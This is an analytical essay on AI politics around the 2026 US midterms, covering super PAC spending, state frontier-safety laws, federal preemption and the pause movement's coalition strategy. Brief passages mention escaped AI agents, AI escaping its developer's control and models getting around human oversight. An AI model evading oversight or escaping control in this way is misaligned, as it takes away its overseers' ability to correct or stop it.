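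Campaign spending deters politicians only if they believe it causes defeats. A super PAC therefore has a reason to back likely winners and claim the credit, which makes its record poor evidence of its influence. CNBC reported after the June primaries that 25 of the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future, the largest industry network, had won the contests decided so far. But the network often chose favourites. Fox News reported that it had pledged $1.5 million to candidates in three reliably Republican districts. President Trump had already endorsed two of those candidates. If each of the 26 had a 90% chance of winning without help, about 23 would have won anyway.

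### The main groups and what they want

Four networks did most of the spending that Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, describes in a guide to AI politics:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.
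- Public First wants binding safety rules for frontier developers and tries to win over both parties. Anthropic has given $40 million to its non-profit arm. Dario Amodei has given to its super PACs.
- Guardrails Alliance tries to make the industry's money "politically toxic" by opposing candidates who benefit from it. Its donors include employees of AI companies and unions of teachers and professors.
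- Tomorrow Together attacks Republicans over AI. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy.

Gage calls the last two groups populist because they object mainly to who controls AI, rather than to the technology.

None of the four lists a pause among its aims. Public First's concerns are the closest to the pause movement's, but its largest known backer, Anthropic, builds frontier models and would have to stop under a pause. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its donation on elections. That condition has limited effect, because a donation that pays for an organisation's other work frees more of its remaining funds for campaigns.

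The pause movement could not have competed at this scale. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $590,428 supporting one House candidate, Aaron Flint of Montana (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), about as much as PauseAI had spent in total since 2023.

Some candidates went further than the super PACs. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's Democratic Senate nominee, had called for a ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. In September, Amodei had persuaded El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, that development must slow down. Rogers lost, despite about $1 million in support from a pro-AI group called Alliance for a Better Future. Since both men wanted to slow AI down, the result is weak evidence that voters preferred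 a ban.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive fight between the two sides was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assembly member who had co-written New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him, and Public First wanted to show that it could protect a politician who regulated the industry.

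Counts of the spending against Bores range from $8.1 million to $8.2 million, but counts of the spending in his support vary more. Stan reports about $15 million from Public First alone. Sledge found that the two networks spent a total of $21.3 million on the race, which implies about $13 million in support of Bores. Leicht puts the spending in his support at $19 million. Some totals may include allied committees, such as one funded by employees of AI companies. By any of these figures, his supporters outspent Leading the Future by at least three to two.

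Bores still lost, finishing second to Micah Lasher. It is hard to know how much the attacks contributed, because Lasher had been the favourite from the start. Leading the Future gained little on policy, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores's defeat may still have frightened politicians who worry about their own seats, even if Lasher votes as Bores would have.

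Fortune (2026) reported that Public First's side had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". The spending did at least make Bores better known. He told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that this kind of attention does harm because a large, visible donation invites the other side to spend in the same race. Each network wants politicians to believe its own account of what AI money can do, so neither can let the other win unopposed. Opponents don't have to match the donation, because they can make it a scandal and turn the race into a fight about AI money. Leicht says that candidates elsewhere have responded by avoiding AI, and that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position. Safety groups can add to this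 caution by attacking legislators who partly agree with them, as one did with advertisements against Lori Trahan.

Leicht proposes spreading the money among many organisations with different politics, so that opponents have no single target and a conservative candidate can accept help from conservatives. This would do less for a politician already under attack. Leicht acknowledges campaign operatives' reply that if nobody had defended Bores, Leading the Future might have gained Fairshake's reputation for ending political careers.

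By the autumn, fear of the super PACs had not stopped candidates from talking about AI in general. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The Democrats' House campaign committee also posts suggested messages online for allied groups, because election law restricts private coordination. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that these messages mentioned AI or data centres in almost half of the key races. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

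But most of the messages Hashim and colleagues describe attacked tax breaks for data centres. A candidate can do that without taking a position on how powerful AI should become, so Leicht's worry may still apply to the questions that matter most for a pause.

### What the money bought in November

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million, according to Transformer's tracker of federal filings, which Gage cites. The industry's side spent $27.9 million of this, and the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Stan, using a different tracker, gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) gives $250 million, which also includes spending by cryptocurrency super PACs.

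Gage's account of the results looks very bad for the industry:

| Group | Races | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Three competitive general-election races | Lost all three |
| Public First, supporting Democrats | Four named candidates | All won |
| Public First, supporting Republicans | Five named candidates | One won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed five candidates | All five lost |
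| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six candidates | All six lost |

Leading the Future's largest loss was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's other candidates mostly ran in safe seats. White points out that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every safe race, but most of the money these PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

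The national swing to the Democrats explains much of this. The party took control of both chambers and gained more than 40 House seats. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) describes this as, by some measures, the party's best result since Watergate. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a column by Casey Newton, who put high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption first among voters' complaints but thought anger at the administration's closeness to big technology companies also mattered.

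Public First backed candidates from both parties, so if its money had decided races, its Republicans should have done nearly as well as its Democrats. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First. A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI industry backed them.

The populists' eleven victories include the defeat of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups targeted him. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. Even Flint lost, in a Montana district that Fox News had called reliably Republican. The tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The national swing against Republicans cannot explain his defeat, so it may be the best evidence that the populists' money mattered, but a sitting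 member can lose for many local reasons.

To measure the money's effect, researchers would have to compare these candidates with similar ones who received none, adjusting for how each district usually votes. Without that comparison, the fairest reading is that AI money may have changed a few close results but did not produce the Democratic majority.

### Did AI decide how people voted?

Polls seem to disagree about how much AI affected people's votes. NBC's exit poll, which Gage cites, found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal found that AI drove the vote of only 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Before the election, fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue, while 22% named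 the economy.

The difference comes largely from the questions. Voters asked to rate one issue can call it major and say the same about ten others, but when asked for the most important issue they can name only one. Someone who cared most about prices and seventh most about data centres could easily be in NBC's 56% but would not be in Cygnal's 1%.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) shows that this concern led few Republicans to change sides. Most Republicans in its exit polls opposed having a data centre in their community, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

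A small group of voters can matter in a close race. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, says politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they make up a small part of the electorate. In a House race with 300,000 voters, 0.5% is 1,500 people, and if they all switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 3,000 votes. The actual effect would be smaller because many of them would already support the candidate they preferred on AI.

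### How the result changed the prospects for a law

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, a larger change than any effect AI had on the election. Mike Johnson will lose the speakership in January 2027, and Ted Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee. Hashim's count on the morning after the vote suggested that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House to override a veto.

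That is much closer than before, when an override needed 20 Republican senators, but it assumes Democrats are united on AI, and they aren't. Hashim expects a bill in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved, and thinks Trump might sign it. Even this optimistic forecast doesn't include a pause.

The industry's threat to punish regulators has also become less believable, and Hashim thinks members of Congress will now fear its super PACs less. Hashim and Irwin reported that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. Leading the Future had even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the kill switch bill. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and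 plans to return in 2028, when the parties may be more evenly matched.

### Why local campaigns against data centres won

Voters went against data centres on 40 of the 41 local measures on the November ballot. According to Mills, they approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers, so the 40 results were not all bans. On the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposed review requirement.

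Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Ohio, Granville and Urbana approved outright bans on data centres, while Defiance and Sunbury banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois questions were advisory. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

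Residents near data centres saw or expected higher electricity bills, demand for water, noise from cooling systems and the loss of land. This reverses the problem Mancur Olson described, because the people near a site bear most of the harm and so have good reason to organise, while the benefits are spread among users all over the world. Residents can also oppose a data centre without giving up any AI product, because the company can run it elsewhere.

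Local campaigns also had decision-makers close by. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents who wanted to overturn the rezoning of land for a $6 billion data centre needed only 1,122 valid signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. No official has to act on the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, however many people sign it. A local campaign can put its question directly to voters without persuading a Speaker or a president, and a town council doesn't have to worry about losing a race with China.

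Local bans are easier to win partly because developers have less reason to fight them. A company that loses one site can look for another, but a national pause would leave it nowhere in the country to train a forbidden model. Before Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban in June, the developer had withdrawn and said it would stay out of the campaign. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that the measure had no formal opposition.

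### Does stopping data centres bring a pause closer?

Newton objects that banning data centres does not regulate AI, since companies can move construction to other states, other countries "or even into space". The 25-megawatt limits in Ohio would still allow a large training run. Assuming each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, 25 megawatts could power roughly 18,000 chips. They could perform 10²⁵ operations, the limit in the Sanders-Casar bill, in about 16 days.

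Enough bans on data centres could still slow the industry. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centres.

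As a rough calculation, suppose American companies planned to triple their computing capacity, from 1 unit to 3, but permanently lost 45% of the increase. They would have 2.1 units, or 30% less than planned. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, better training methods would make up the difference in about four months. The actual delay could be longer if companies also need the missing chips for experiments, or shorter if they build abroad. Either way, development would slow but continue.

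A federal moratorium would at least stop companies from moving to another state. H.R. 9442, the House version of the Senate moratorium bill, would halt data centre construction until Congress passes safeguards. According to *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a Resistbot petition supporting the bill, those safeguards would prevent new data centres from raising utility bills or harming the environment, give affected communities a say, and bar public subsidies.

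A company could meet all four of those conditions by paying for its own power plant, recycling its water and winning over the neighbours, and then use the new building to train a far more dangerous model. To serve as a pause, the moratorium would have to last until developers could also show that their most advanced systems were safe. Adding that condition might lose the campaign some support, because people who want lower electricity bills would have to wait for the solution to a scientific problem that nobody knows how to solve.

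The local campaigns may be more useful to the pause movement as a source of organised people. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, said many voters felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one specific thing. Some of them might support slowing AI down. But Mamo warned against treating local opposition as a mandate for a national ban, since parts of the country want the investment. PauseAI would have to persuade people who have just kept a data centre out of their own town to care about what companies train elsewhere.

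## State laws, federal preemption and the price of a broad coalition

Town councils have acted on AI, and so have state legislatures, which have passed binding laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. AI safety groups helped to write these laws. None of them pauses AI development, but they are the main thing that campaigners have won in the United States by asking for less than a pause. Much of the AI industry wants Congress to override them.

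### What three state bills asked for and got

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the most ambitious of them, California's SB 1047, in February 2024. Its sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

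Wiener made major concessions before the final vote. The first version of the bill created a state agency for frontier models, made lying to it punishable as perjury, and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August 2024 Wiener dropped the agency and the perjury charge and narrowed the power to sue before harm occurred. Fortune reports that Anthropic then gave the bill tentative support in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Newsom vetoed it that September. He thought it would stifle innovation, and he objected that it held large models to strict standards regardless of how people used them, while ignoring small models that might be just as dangerous.

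Newsom then asked a group of academics to propose something better, and Wiener expanded his next bill, SB 53, to follow their report. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Wiener dropped a proposal for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

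New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, written by Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text with California's wording. The sponsors won back a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but lost the ban and most of the fines.

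| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No (Wiener cut it) | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No (cut in talks with Hochul) |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
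| Result | Vetoed in 2024 | Law since 2026 | Law from 2027 |

The laws that survived mostly make companies publish what they plan to do about risk. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, conceded in an interview published by Zershaaneh Qureshi that many companies were already doing this voluntarily. She thinks the real gain is that states are building the capacity to regulate. SB 53 also brings a legal gain, because California can now fine a company that breaks its own plan. But a $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as large.

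Some supporters of a pause think campaigners have asked for too little. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* rejects working within the status quo and argues that campaigners should widen the range of policies that politicians take seriously until a pause is plausible, even if they later settle for something else. The history of these bills only partly supports that view. SB 1047, the most demanding of them, failed, and New York's bill started out stronger than California's SB 53 but ended up close to it. But without the fight over SB 1047, Newsom would probably not have commissioned the report behind SB 53.

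The veto also became more awkward for Newsom as he prepared to run for president. Few voters had heard of SB 1047 when he vetoed it in 2024, but Ali (2026), in *How Democrats Helped Unleash The AI Tech Bros*, attacked him from the left for vetoing a bill, presumably SB 1047, that would have made AI "kill switches" mandatory.

### Why companies want a single federal law

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, and Congress decides how far the override goes. It lets states set a minimum wage above the federal one, but it bars most states from setting their own exhaust limits for new cars.

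AI companies want a federal ceiling partly because they release the same model in every state, so the strictest large state in effect regulates the whole country. If several states set conflicting rules on testing, a developer might be unable to obey them all. On frontier safety, such conflicts are still mostly a future worry, because New York copied so much of California's law.

Companies also find it easier to lobby one legislature than fifty. Congress rarely passes laws on technology, so a company that persuades it to block state laws may face no rules.

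Preemption is a particular threat to the pause movement. While Congress and the White House refuse a pause, a state could still try to pass one. Several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, but they could easily evade a pause there by moving their training runs to another state. A federal ban on state laws about AI development would remove even this limited option.

### How the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium

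In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. They chose that bill because the Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, so Democrats could not filibuster it. Democrats had 47 votes and needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium.

Senate rules limit such bills to matters of taxing and spending, so Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. He also tried to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. They agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws like Tennessee's and for child safety. Steve Bannon and child safety groups attacked the deal, and Blackburn abandoned it a day later. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who had led the opposition, in an amendment to remove the moratorium.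 The amendment passed 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July, with only Thom Tillis against.

The alliance behind that vote brought together unions, civil rights groups and nearly every Democrat with Senator Josh Hawley, 17 Republican governors and Bannon, who once ran the right-wing news site Breitbart. State attorneys general from both parties also objected to losing their powers.

The final vote count makes this alliance look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium because it was certain to lose. The outcome depended on the fourth Republican vote, and conservatives such as Bannon had far more influence over it than any AI safety group.

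The companies and their allies kept trying. The following month, investors and executives founded Leading the Future. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, told Fortune that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. In December 2025, after Congress had declined to add preemption to the annual defence bill, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the companies still needed Congress to pass preemption.

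### The Trahan-Obernolte offer

On 4 June 2026, Lori Trahan, Jay Obernolte and two more members from each party released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered safety groups something in return.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would preempt state laws for three years in exchange for new requirements on frontier developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect unpublished model weights, respond to incidents and manage models they use only internally, including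 the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They could be liable for up to $1 million a day.

Audits would also take place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Leicht adds that the draft would have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models.

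Much of this repeated California's law, but the audits and the daily fines went further. A company that broke a rule for 90 days could owe $90 million under the draft, compared with at most $1 million under California's law if a court counted that as one violation.

In return, no state could apply a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States would keep their laws on how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said California would lose a law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of a law on watermarks for AI-made content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would help enforce the federal version.

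AI safety groups refused to support the draft. Brad Carson, who runs Public First and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for regulation into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control. But he thought that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that this one didn't. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but found that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it.

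Americans for Responsible Innovation had started advertising against Trahan in Massachusetts earlier that week, before the draft was public. Leicht complains that the campaign ignored the safety rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

That described the draft loosely at best. A law to protect children from chatbots mostly regulates deployment, which the draft left to the states. Opponents replied that the clause would reach further in practice, and it might have. A company sued under a chatbot law could argue that it would have to retrain its model to comply, and that the state was therefore regulating development. The word "specifically" would have helped the state's lawyers, but judges would have had to decide whether that argument held.

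### Should the safety groups have taken the deal?

Carson argues for refusing on the grounds that states have protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. State laws also give safety groups leverage, because companies will offer something to get rid of them. Once the laws are gone, the groups have less to trade for the next federal rule. The three-year limit only partly solves this problem, because AI changes a great deal in three years and the states would then have to start again.

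Opponents also had reason to distrust the process. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that about a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted preemption. Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Such trips are common and don't prove that a company wrote any part of the draft, but this one gave opponents a simple explanation for why preemption was in it.

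The groups also expected Congress to offer better terms later, as more voters came to worry about AI and more states passed laws.

Leicht liked the draft and thought its safety gains were real, but admits that it would probably have failed anyway. His main objection is to the signal sent to other legislators. Those who want to make frontier AI safe but disagree with the coalition about copyright or privacy have now seen what happened to a colleague who tried to compromise. Leicht wonders how many possible co-sponsors were scared away.

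People who expect superintelligence soon have a further reason to bargain, because a better deal in 2028 is worth little to them if they think the danger may arrive in 2027. Refusing to trade therefore seems inconsistent with the movement's own forecasts, unless the draft's audits would have done too little to prevent extinction for their loss to matter. Many pause supporters probably believe that, since the draft would have let companies train any model they liked as long as they published a plan.

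So far, waiting has improved the terms but has not produced a law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill that followed in July, the first FRONTIER Act. The bill kept independent audits and incident reports, varied its requirements by developer size, and still aimed to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, as the groups had wanted, though Trahan's sets no binding federal standards. A bill will still need votes from Republican senators, who will probably ask for preemption again.

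Steinhauser's test points to a compromise that neither side tried hard to reach. Under it, Congress would have overridden a state's frontier safety law only where the federal rule was at least as strict, and left state laws on training data and watermarks alone. Companies would still have gained a single set of rules for their most expensive models. Cruz might have refused even that, but the advertisements gave Trahan little reason to find out whether he would.

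### Allies who care about something else

Safety groups turned down the draft partly because of their allies. The alliance that had defeated the moratorium included child safety groups, unions and populists, and Leicht thinks most of them would never give up state laws in return for rules about catastrophic risk. Whether the alliance was worth giving up such a deal is now one of the main disputes among people who want to slow AI down.

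Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for the group Humans First, thinks campaigners have no choice but to form a broad coalition. He told Transformer that AI safety would never outweigh the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". McCoy describes lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms, and the unaccountable power of a few billionaires as the disease. On this view, someone who joins because of the symptoms is already fighting the power that could lead to extinction. John Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, says campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination", and that those who refuse are getting nowhere.

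The manager of Zohran Mamdani's successful general-election campaign for mayor of New York, now an adviser to Guardrails Alliance, makes a more economic argument in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026). The post argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk, including a pause, will also reduce AI companies' profits. It concludes that safety advocates should expect no help from Anthropic or OpenAI when it matters, and should join people with long experience of fighting corporations. It adds that laws on jobs, health benefits or chatbots in schools also help, because the harms they address leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe.

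The last step in that argument is the weakest. A union contract may make a country fairer, but it is hard to see how it would stop an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. The point about profits is better, though it shows only that both groups have the same opponent.

Some possible allies doubt that the danger exists. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) reports that many on the left dismiss the alarm as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps to sell it, though the article itself accepts that the danger is real. When the companies asked for a slowdown in September, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the real reason might be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money. People who think this may support a law against the companies but see no reason for a pause.

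Groups that don't share the fear of extinction can still support part of the agenda. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* has brought more than 50 grassroots organisations, including the climate group Sunrise, together against Leading the Future. Its summary of the industry's aims lists mass surveillance, replacing workers and legal immunity when AI causes harm. The list doesn't include extinction, but the campaign objects to shielding companies whose AI kills hundreds or thousands of people. Strict liability for mass deaths would appeal to both camps and might make a developer hesitate before training a system it could not control.

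Leicht predicts that such a coalition will drop extinction risk first, because its other causes are easier to explain and more popular. He would rather have separate organisations with narrow concerns, such as artists on copyright or young people on child safety, that could join some campaigns and stay out of others. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever brings organised voters will decide what the law covers.

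The two fights over preemption support part of Leicht's warning. Removing the moratorium was easy for a mixed alliance because its members only had to oppose it, and they could do so for different reasons. To accept the Trahan draft, they would have had to agree on what to give up.

A larger coalition has more voters behind it, but if every partner has a veto, it can accept far fewer deals. As a rough illustration, suppose each partner would accept 70% of the deals that Congress might offer, and each decides independently of the others. A coalition of two could then accept 49% of the deals, and a coalition of five only 17%.

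Trahan and Obernolte had tried to get round this by including measures on workers, but labour groups still opposed the draft. The measures may have been too weak, or unions may have had more to lose from preemption than they could gain from a federal bill on frontier models.

The prediction that the subject of extinction would disappear has been less accurate. The advertisements against Trahan did leave it out. In April, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that traditional safety advocates were disappointed by the direction populism was taking, just after Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had released their bill to stop data centres. But by September Sanders had introduced a ban on superintelligence, and one of December's proposals would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The escaped agents and the employees' warnings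 contributed a lot to this change, so the coalition was not solely responsible for it, but its populist members did not push the subject out.

Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, argues that people who really believe in a catastrophe should compromise on their preferred policies to prevent it. Hauser, who leads a progressive watchdog group, directs this argument at safety advocates, but it supports bargaining equally well. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone should be willing to give up a law on training data if that secures an effective halt. The Trahan draft was a poor test of that willingness because it did not offer such a halt.

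### How AI safety became a party issue

Advocates who rely on allies from one side of politics can also lose influence when the other side governs. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* describes how AI safety lost its neutrality. In 2023 few politicians understood AI, and they were glad to have experts explain it. Advocates could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about big technology companies. Then President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and the fight over SB 1047 forced experts to take sides in public. By 2025 a Republican aide could look up a visiting expert's position on SB 1047 in one search and advise the senator to ignore whatever else the expert said.

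The political scientist Gabriel Lenz showed in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policies. In the 2008 presidential election, for example, both Barack Obama and John McCain promised to cap greenhouse gas emissions. Two years later, after Democrats had tried to pass a cap, most Republican candidates opposed one.

In early 2025 Leicht thought AI safety was in the worst possible position. Republicans were ready to punish it because they associated it with Democrats, who did not care enough to defend it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance dismissed talk of AI safety at a summit in Paris, and few Democrats objected.

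Democrats now care more about AI regulation. In October, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action had threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulation. After the midterms, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the results as a success for both Democrats and advocates of AI regulation.

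The same results weakened support for AI safeguards among Republicans in Congress. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported a plan to build support for safeguards on the right in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. But most of the Republicans on Gage's list of Public First candidates lost in November, so the new Congress will have fewer Republicans who might co-sponsor a bill.

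A law that one party passes alone can survive. No Republican voted for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance, and in 2017 the Senate came within one vote of repealing much of it. The law lasted partly because repeal would have taken insurance away from millions of people. A pause on AI would have no such defenders, because nobody could identify the people it had saved.

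Leicht doubts that campaigners can win Republican support by renaming safety "security", because Republicans will notice that the demands are the same. "Bipartisan fit has to be bought," he writes, which means giving up policies that matter to other members of the coalition. In that essay he also advised against pursuing state laws, warning that the movement would be held responsible for every unpopular clause in them. He seems to have been wrong about that, since those laws became the model for the federal draft and gave safety groups the one thing they could offer that companies wanted. But to win over Republicans such as Cruz, safety groups would probably have to concede it, and their allies on the left have already refused to do so.

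## How movements are captured or redirected

A movement can win politicians' attention and still be captured, meaning that other actors use the movement, or the rules it wins, for their own ends. Leicht expects populist allies to do this to the campaign for AI safety, but the AI industry could do it too.

In 2026 a reader commenting on the account by da Rui and Fournes relayed an argument from a private group chat. It held that campaigners for a pause are gathering much political will but have little skill in using it. Politicians, lobbyists and companies have far more skill, so one of them will sooner or later take over the public's concern and steer it towards something the campaigners never wanted. The reader noted that the chat seemed hostile to any halt in AI research. The reader agreed that capture was a real danger, but did not think it so likely or so harmful that campaigners should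 give up.

In the chat's main example, the leading AI companies form a consortium to regulate themselves. When the government sets up a panel to decide who may do AI research, the consortium gets a seat on it. The panel turns down everyone else, while the consortium's members continue their work under an exemption for "safety research". Even an international treaty might contain this exemption, because few people want to ban work on making AI safe. The exemption would also be hard to write narrowly, because testing whether a method can control a very powerful model requires access to one.

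Another reader replied that this would still be better than open competition, since fewer companies would be racing. That could be true if the members slowed down once they had no rivals. But only a handful of companies are at the frontier today, so shutting out the others would remove few competitors. The remaining companies would also have more money and influence to resist the next law.

A movement can lose control of its demand in at least four ways:

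- Symbolic concession: the government offers something that resembles the demand but obliges nobody to change course.
- Loophole: a binding rule exempts the activity that the movement wanted to stop.
- Control of the regulator: companies gain influence over the agency that is supposed to police them, for example through its staff, its information or its funding.
- Borrowed language: opponents use the movement's words to promote a policy of their own.

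### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple, treated both sides equally, and became far more popular than any campaign about AI. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed. Referendums on the freeze in 1982 covered about a third of the American electorate, and the campaign won in nine of the ten states that voted. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and at least one legislative chamber in each of 23 states had endorsed it.

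Congress was slower. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted, by a margin of two, to replace a freeze resolution with a call for negotiated reductions. That December, after the midterm elections, the House voted to delete $988 million for building the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* called this the first time in memory that either chamber had voted against a nuclear weapon.

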